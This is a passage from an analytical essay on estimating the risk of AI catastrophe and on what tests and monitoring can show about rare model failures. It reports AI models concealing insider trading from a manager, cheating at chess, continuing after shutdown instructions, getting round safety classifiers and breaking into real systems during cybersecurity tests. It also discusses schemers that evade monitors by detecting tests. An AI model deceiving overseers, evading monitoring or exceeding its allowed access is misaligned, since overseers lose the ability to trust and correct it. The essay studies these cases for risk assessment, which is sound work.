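Harms can argue for the last row, because he regards a ban after a frightening incident as agreement that people shouldn't build advanced AI. The remaining dispute is mostly about the AI's goals. Bentham's Bulldog thinks ordinary training has a 70% chance of producing acceptable goals. If he put that chance at zero, the figure in the last row would be 80%.

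The lists of estimates that circulate online usually drop these conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures for "doom" from less than 0.01% to 99.9%. The lowest is from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton (10–20%) and Yoshua Bengio (20%) for their work on neural networks, so expertise doesn't account for the difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that some of these people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment. Belrose and Pope's "perhaps 0.1% or less" is an estimate for scheming, so it isn't comparable to the low figures for doom on this list.

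Estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Carlsmith's original 5% covered almost fifty years and included disempowerment without extinction, so we can't simply say that Hubinger is twice as worried.

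Some researchers object to estimating these probabilities at all. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast, and survival would not refute a forecast of 10%. But researchers can test some of the steps behind a forecast, such as whether systems that behave well in training also behave well elsewhere. This is a reason to prefer estimates that set out their steps, despite the problems with multiplying the steps' probabilities.

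### What surveys of researchers ask

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its 2024 survey. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech news site SMARTmania. Among the 1,489 people who answered the question about human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18%. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so the result could be skewed if worried researchers were more or less likely than others to reply.

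Respondents' estimates varied widely around the mean. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. For the mean to reach 18%, the most worried quarter must have averaged at least 36%.

In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median's later rise to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that researchers' fears have doubled. The mean rose by less than two percentage points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their minds. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one of the four wordings it used in 2023 had already produced a median of 10%.

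These questions are about outcomes. A researcher who answers 10% might think that AI has a 50% chance of getting dangerous goals and that people would lose control in a fifth of those cases. Another might give dangerous goals a 10% chance and expect them always to be fatal. A third, worried only about governments using obedient AI to crush their populations, could also answer 10% while putting the chance of dangerous goals near zero. A survey would need separate questions about the causes to distinguish these views.

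Answers about outcomes also depend on what the respondent expects people to do about the danger. One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists probably assume governments will restrict AI. If so, it would be a mistake to use their low estimates as an argument against restrictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasts by experts, the public and people with good forecasting records. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article carried by insider.gr. This question is more definite, because deaths are easier to count than disempowerment. But it is even less directly about an AI's goals, because it includes a plague that a person makes with an AI's help and leaves out a takeover that kills no one.

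### How the question changes the answer

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the format in which people give them. In an earlier forecasting tournament run by the institute, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven answers of exactly zero, which break Cromwell's rule. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million can easily write "1 in 1,000,000", but if a form requires a percentage, they have to write 0.0001%. Rounding this up to 1% makes the estimate 10,000 times as large, and rounding it down to 0% also breaks Cromwell's rule.

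Rounding of this kind barely affects a mean. If half the people in a survey wrote 1% when they meant one in a million, the mean would be too high by about half a percentage point. But the rounding matters a great deal for judging whether the sceptics think the risk is worth spending money on. The quarter of researchers who gave AI Impacts an answer of 1% or less may include some who meant one in a hundred and others who only meant "very unlikely".

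Other choices can also affect the large estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked the audience a version of the 2023 question. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and their question had an added parenthesis about AI advancing "unimpeded". Any of these differences could have raised the answers, and so could two years of progress in AI. The word "unimpeded" may be important because it excludes some of the precautions that the researchers were free to count on.

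Survey results can also be reported as answers to a different question from the one respondents were given. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. In one survey question, the experts predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that AI had followed a "rapid" path by 2030. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly, because an expert could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

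Asking more respondents doesn't make an estimate more reliable if they all learned the answer from the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their typical answer was close to the median of AI Impacts' latest survey. This is weak evidence about the risk itself, because the models are trained on human writing that includes many articles about earlier surveys.

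### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone who calculates a very low probability has usually assumed that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. The argument gives only the probability of X if A is true, written P(X | A). The probability we want is

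P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% risk of the catastrophe if it does. The first part of the sum is still about one in a billion. The second is 1% × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as large. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. (In Ord and colleagues' own example, the risk if the argument is flawed is only 1 in 1,000, which leaves just over one in a million.)

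A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions from medical journals, which implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the background theory, the model of the particular case or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

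Their main test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of a relevant flaw, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total risk would be 10⁻¹². That may be acceptable, but it is 10²⁸ times the figure Mangano gave.

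Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a middling estimate. But when an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt raises the estimate, because almost any other answer is higher. For the same reason, doubt lowers estimates close to 100%. The next table applies the formula to figures of the sizes people give for AI. It assumes, purely for illustration, a 10% chance that each argument is flawed and a 20% risk if it is.

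| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 99% | 91.1% |

Allowing for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong hardly changes an estimate like Carlsmith's. It makes one as low as Belrose and Pope's for scheming about twenty times as large, and it moves Yudkowsky's supposed 99% much further from certainty. To keep either extreme estimate, a person has to be extremely confident in the argument as well as its conclusion.

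The total in the first row depends mostly on the 20%, so that figure needs its own justification. It should be the probability we would give if we had never heard the argument, or had heard it and found the mistake. Someone who thinks scheming is a strange idea with little else in its favour might put this probability at 1%, and the total would then be 0.19%. A small risk can therefore stay small even when we allow for error in the argument. But lowering the first argument's estimate can't bring the total below P(X | not A) × P(not A).

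A second argument for the same conclusion can lower that limit. If two independent arguments each give a risk of one in a billion, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the total risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. This works only if the arguments wouldn't fail for the same reason. Two arguments that AI will be safe are not much better than one if both assume that developers would catch a schemer in testing.

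## What can tests of current models show about rare behaviour?

Developers can catch a schemer in testing only if it does something suspicious while they are watching, which it may do very rarely or never. People easily confuse two kinds of test results about rare behaviour: existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur, and rates, which measure how often it does.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses an experiment in which researchers told a language model to manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure to make money and gave it an insider tip. When its manager later asked about its trading, the model sometimes hid its use of the tip. The researchers called their result an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues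 think people who cite such results often leave out this caveat.

"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". She may have invented a phrase for a new thing, but an ape that signs all day will sometimes put two apt signs together by chance, and nobody had worked out how often to expect that. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

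Counting how often a behaviour occurs helps only if the study defines that behaviour well. In a study of models playing chess against a very strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated, but the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

Many experiments also lack a control. Some researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs, then tell it to shut itself down, and report that it sometimes carries on. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, where the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown test is probably a response to conflicting instructions and is little evidence that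 it wants to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even that it is unlikely in future models. A defender of the experiments can reply that one example is enough to refute the claim that scheming cannot happen. If a developer says that its assistant never lies to the people it works for, one clear lie proves the developer wrong, however many honest answers the assistant also gives.

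This is a good reply to the complaint that the examples are rare, but it doesn't answer the complaint about controls. One example is enough only if it is an example of the behaviour in question. If a model lies after its instructions cast it as a ruthless trader, that shows it can play the role, but not that it would lie to its own developers.

### No failures in a thousand runs

Suppose the factory system goes through *n* test runs without once diverting any steel. If it fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can find the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result:

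(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes a thousand test runs without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were any higher, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. How sure they should be that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on what they believed before the test, so it may not be 95%.

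A single failure also leaves the rate uncertain. If the system diverts steel in one run out of 1,000, the 90% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 210.

Testers also have fewer independent trials than they seem to. If they run ten scenarios a hundred times each, they have 1,000 runs but only ten scenarios. Some failures depend entirely on the scenario, so that they happen in every run of it or in none. For failures like these *n* is ten, and the share of scenarios that would cause one could be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is only approximate when *n* is small.)

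The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. A thousand clean runs on ordinary weekday orders give little evidence of what the system would do if its managers were on holiday and its main supplier had just gone bankrupt.

### Many uses of one model

Even a very low failure rate can produce failures if people use a system often enough. As with a rare defect across many systems, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate per use. For a one-in-a-million rate and a million uses, that is about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of inputs, while models in use handle billions a day. The table takes the highest failure rate consistent with a set of tests that found no failures and applies it to a million uses.

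| Test runs without a failure | Highest rate that fits | Expected failures in a million uses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.01 | 1% |

Testers would need hundreds of millions of clean runs to be fairly sure of a million uses without a failure. Often they don't need to be that sure. For example, if a failure means that somebody has to put some steel back, 30 failures in a million uses would hardly matter.

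This reasoning treats each use of a system as an independent draw, which is reasonable for occasional mistakes. Whether a system misreads an instruction, for example, depends on the instruction and on some randomness in the output. But every copy of a model has the same parameters, so if training gives the model a bad goal, all the copies have it. The chance of a bad goal may therefore apply once per training run rather than once per use.

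Suppose a company will use two factory systems a million times each. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking a machine by mistake in each use. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of having learned a goal in training that would make it wreck a machine every time. The expected number of wrecked machines is one in both cases. But the first system has a 63% chance of wrecking at least one, and the company can learn from the accident. The second has a 0.0001% chance of wrecking any, and if it wrecks one, it will probably wreck many more before anybody understands why. Using one copy of the second system to check another might not help, since both would have the same goal.

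It is therefore a mistake to apply the formula for repeated uses to a credence about a model's goal. A 1-in-1,000 credence that a model has a bad goal stays the same whether the company runs one copy or a million. The chance that at least one model has a bad goal does grow with the number of models developers train separately, but more slowly than the formula implies if their training is similar.

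Counting each training run as one trial also leaves very few trials. Suppose a company has trained 20 models and somehow knows that none of them has a dangerous goal. By the same calculation as before, its training method could still produce a model with such a goal up to 14% of the time.

Some bad behaviour falls between a slip and a goal that a model pursues everywhere. Belrose and Pope expect trained models to have habits that depend on context. A bad habit might, for example, appear only in one unusual kind of negotiation. Every copy of the model would have the habit, but most uses would not trigger it.

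Clean tests can still be evidence against a bad goal if the goal would sometimes cause visible misbehaviour. Suppose testers start with a 10% credence that a model has such a goal, then see 1,000 clean runs. Their new credence depends on how often the goal would have caused visible misbehaviour. For simplicity, the table assumes that a model without the goal would never misbehave.

| How often a bad goal would show | Credence after 1,000 clean runs |
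|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 0.0005% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 9.9% |
| Never during tests | 10% |

As with the lookalike goals in training, more tests of the same kind can't lower the credence in the last row. Testers need other evidence, such as an understanding of the training method or of how the model works internally.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast failures that don't appear in a small set of tests. A language model's output is partly random, so a question that it refuses to answer 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Their method uses the chance that a query (an input to the model) leads to a particular behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Developers can measure this by sampling many outputs, or sometimes by reading the probabilities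 that the model assigns to particular words, even if the behaviour never occurs.

The highest elicitation probabilities account for much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest one grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

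With invented figures, the pattern might look like this:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the riskiest query's probability of a bad result halves, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹. Sampling one output for each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly reveal nothing wrong. But the near misses would show that a company receiving 100,000 queries should expect one that often gets a bad result.

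Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It underestimated the worst result 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

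They also tried to forecast misaligned choices. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what job it is doing. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases where forecasting matters most, when no prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%.

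These results suggest that developers can learn a lot about failures they haven't yet seen, though choosing an answer on a quiz isn't the same as acting on it. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour over at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and they assumed that the later queries would be of the same kind. The method also needs some warning signs in the test results, such as a model picking a power-seeking answer 2% of the time. A schemer waiting for a signal that testers never show it might give no such warning.

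Earlier work estimates the chance that a model will output a particular rare word across a distribution of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on very small models. Some methods search for inputs that would trigger the word, then correct the estimate for having searched. Others extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. In one comparison, always guessing the same probability gave an average error score of 6.5, the better of the two extrapolation methods scored 3.8, and the best search method scored 2.2.

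*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that both approaches have trouble with the rarest outputs. A search often finds no triggering input, which gives an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high. The paper's own method multiplies a series of conditional probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous step has happened. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate one such step. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog also multiplied conditional probabilities to forecast catastrophe, but here researchers can measure each probability instead of guessing it.

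### Counting failures in real use

Developers can also count how often a behaviour occurs when people use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, reports on monitoring inside the company. The monitors caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to get into a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. It found no malicious actions and no sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

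A rate just under 0.01% would allow nearly 100 such attempts in every million outputs. As Anthropic interprets them, these attempts are evidence that instrumental reasoning can lead a model to bypass a restriction in pursuit of an ordinary goal, as Bostrom would expect. They are hardly evidence of a strange final goal. Both conclusions depend on what the monitors could notice and how Anthropic interpreted it.

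*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests.

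The four cases are hard to turn into a rate because the result depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found the first three after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. If we count each incident once, that is about 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts in which a model had no chance to do anything similar. Only about 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for Anthropic to look more closely.

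To predict what a model would do with another real opportunity, we would want to know the rate per real opportunity, but neither search shows how many real opportunities there were. That rate could be much higher than 1 in 47,000 if few of the 141,000 tests had a working connection.

The first search also missed one of the four incidents, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. When a search finds nothing, the upper limit that the rule of three puts on the failure rate has to be raised to allow for missed failures. The limit doubles if monitors notice only half of all failures, and if a model can hide its failures from them completely, a clean result sets no limit on the rate.

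### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters because the rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the tests, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test makes every test an unusual input. Suppose that only a share *u* of the tests look real to the model, and that it always behaves well in the others. The highest rate of failure in real use that fits a clean result then becomes roughly

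3 ÷ (*n* × *u*).

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of similar cases. But a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so only tests that look real to it are good evidence of how it behaves in real use. If a tenth of the 1,000 tests look real, the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour in real use is about 3% instead of 0.3%. If none of them do, testers can't put any limit on that rate, however many tests they run.

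Summerfield and colleagues warn against exaggerating this ability. In the study they discuss, models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test of a language model, which isn't the same as recognising that they are being tested themselves. Similarly, a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "evaluation awareness", but test results could still be misleading. A model might respond differently to inputs that look like tests merely because training rewarded especially careful behaviour on such inputs. Its behaviour in tests would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, even if it didn't know it was being tested.

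Anthropic reports elevated evaluation awareness in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models. To reduce this awareness, its testers used real company code and started from real work sessions that would have given a model particularly good opportunities to undermine the company. Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. Realistic tests raise *u*, but testers may struggle to estimate *u* for a model that is good at hiding its evaluation awareness.

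The four incidents show that mistaking a real situation for a test can also be dangerous. Anthropic's partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the systems they broke into were real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models, which it describes as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that readily believes its surroundings are simulated may do more harm in the real world than in a well-sealed test.

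Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. It gives good evidence about slips and about schemers too impatient to wait for a good opportunity. It gives much weaker evidence about patient schemers, because weeks of ordinary work might never include an opportunity worth taking.

### What "very low" and "low" mean

Developers have to judge from all this evidence whether to release a model. Anthropic publishes its judgement in words rather than as a number. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about safety, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*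 (2025) that Anthropic explained the phrase as meaning that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 don't pose a "significant" risk of this kind. This explanation is no more precise, because a reader could take either wording to mean 1 in 100 or one in a million.

Anthropic used the same rating for several later models, with small changes:

- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, gives the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.
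- The card for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, gives it as very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, raises it to "low".
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, leaves it at "low".

Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" in a company-wide risk report published on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it had become more uncertain after disclosing the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The models involved hadn't changed between July and August. Anthropic's credence changed because it learned about things that some of them had already done. It was right to revise the rating, but the revision also shows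 that July's "very low" was based on incomplete evidence.

None of these ratings is the probability that a model has a dangerous goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates the chance that a model is misaligned from the chance that the company would limit the harm. It distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in some. It says that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if it existed. If these phrases meant 1% and 60%, to use invented figures, the risk of catastrophe from this source would be 1% × 40%, or 0.4%, but the probability of a badly misaligned model would be 1%.

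Anthropic gives four reasons for judging such misalignment "very unlikely", but it makes a weaker claim for each one alone. It judges the misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and also based on its assessment of the current ones. Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned lead it only to "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of the training methods it used. Together the four reasons could support a stronger conclusion, but the first two both assume that a misaligned model would have left some trace, so both could fail if that assumption is wrong.

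For this reason, a good deal depends on another of Anthropic's claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are the abilities a model would need to undermine the company's oversight without being noticed. We can use Ord and colleagues' formula to see how much depends on it. Suppose that the chance of severe, pervasive misalignment is 0.1% if the models can't hide it and 5% if they can, and that there is a 10% chance that they can. The total is

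(0.1% × 90%) + (5% × 10%) ≈ 0.6%,

and about five-sixths of it comes from the possibility that the models can hide.

Anthropic tests whether models can do harmful side tasks without being caught. On two sets of these tests, Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. The tests measure what a model can do when testers ask for it, so they don't show that it would choose to do it. They may also underestimate the ability of a model that is deliberately doing badly.

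Earlier ratings depended partly on the models' limitations. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the model's unreliability at complex tasks as one reason for thinking it couldn't undermine its own assessment. That reason is sensible for one model but gets weaker as models improve, and developers are working hard to improve them.

Outside reviewers have mostly assessed this reasoning without repeating the tests. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident in the rating because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence that isn't available when a developer decides whether to release a model.

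Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, also for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight and expect future reviews to have different terms. Reviewers with this much access can notice when a conclusion is stronger than the evidence Anthropic describes, but they can't find an incident that the document leaves out, just as Anthropic's first search missed the fourth one.

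## When is a probability small enough to ignore?

Even if reviewers knew exactly how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, they would still have to decide whether the risk was worth acting on. People ignore small risks all the time and couldn't get through a day otherwise, but it is hard to say which risks they may ignore and why.

### Three centuries of thresholds

Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, called a thing possible if it had "even a very small part of certainty" and morally certain if its probability came close enough to complete certainty. His nephew Nicolaus introduced the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value. In 1714 he suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, so that the game's enormous but improbable prizes would no longer count.

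Later writers proposed specific thresholds. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, translate a 1777 work in which the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. According to his mortality tables, this was the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, and men of that age don't fear it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports that the mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought worried nobody.

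Émile Borel, another mathematician, used a scale that *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* calls more refined than Buffon's. According to the TalkOrigins Archive, he took one in a million as negligible for a single person, because that was the rate of traffic deaths in Paris. He divided this by a billion, roughly the number of people alive, to get a threshold for the whole Earth, and set the threshold for the cosmos at 10⁻⁵⁰. Borel meant only a rule of thumb, to be worked out afresh for each problem, but some creationists cite "Borel's law" as proof that life could not have begun by chance.

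Each possible number of flips in the St. Petersburg game adds $1 to its expected value. If we ignore outcomes below a probability threshold, the game is worth $1 for each outcome that remains.

| Threshold | Value of the game |
|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
| Borel, for one person: 1 in a million | $19 |
| Borel, for the Earth: 1 in 10¹⁵ | $49 |
| Borel, for the cosmos: 1 in 10⁵⁰ | $166 |

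Buffon's figure of 1 in 10,000 is a chance of dying per day. A man who runs that risk every day for a year has about a 3.6% chance of dying, so he might sensibly ignore the risk each day and still buy life insurance.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends Nicolaus Bernoulli's idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). His rule is to set very small probabilities to zero before calculating expected utility, however much is at stake. He argues that without this rule, people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, probably end up poor and "on death's door" for nothing. Monton thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds, and suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion.

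Monton's threshold is only just high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word, which is a fifth of the threshold. If Pascal had said 1 in a quadrillion, he would have had to pay under Monton's rule. Kosonen doubts that any threshold rules out all the objectionable gambles and nothing else, since a gamble just above the threshold looks as foolish as one just below it. Making it vague may help a little.

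The rule also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Say the factory system has a 1 in 100 chance of wrecking the plant next week. If we list a separate outcome for each second when the wrecking might start, each has a probability of about 1 in 60 million, and anyone using Buffon's threshold would ignore them all. Cibinel (2023) points out in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, none of which we should ignore.

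One remedy is to count equally good outcomes as the same outcome, but this fails when every outcome differs slightly in value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. We order the outcomes from worst to best and set aside only those at the two ends whose combined probability is below the threshold. We use these only to break ties. The wrecked plant then still counts as a 1 in 100 chance, however finely we divide that outcome.

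Treating a risk as zero also removes any reason to reduce it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude a possibility become indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one. An engineer with Buffon's threshold would pay nothing to cut the risk of an explosion from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million. Under tail discounting, the engineer would accept the improvement if it were free but still wouldn't pay for it.

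A person who discounts small probabilities can also lose money by predictably changing their mind. Suppose someone with Buffon's threshold prefers a 1-in-5,000 chance of $1 million to a certain $1, but must first win a 1-in-10 draw to get either one. Before the draw, their chance of the million is only 1 in 50,000, which they ignore, so they would pay a cent to swap it for the dollar. If they win the draw, the chance is 1 in 5,000 again, and they would pay another cent to swap back. They have then paid two cents to end up with the gamble they started with. Kosonen thinks such arguments, called money pumps, may be one of the hardest problems for every version of discounting.

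Accumulation matters more, though, when many people share a risk. In one of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are 50,000 systems, each with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance, and all of them fire, the chance that at least one hits the asteroid is about 92%. If every operator ignores chances below Buffon's threshold, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits Earth. Similarly, someone who shoots into the air at a crowded party imposes a negligible risk on each guest but will probably hit somebody.

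Kosonen considers letting people ask whether their group as a whole has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. The operators would then fire, but a lone operator with the same system should not. What someone ought to do would therefore depend on the choices of strangers. That seems odd, though much less bad than letting the asteroid hit.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show that giving up on thresholds doesn't solve the problem. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

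| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
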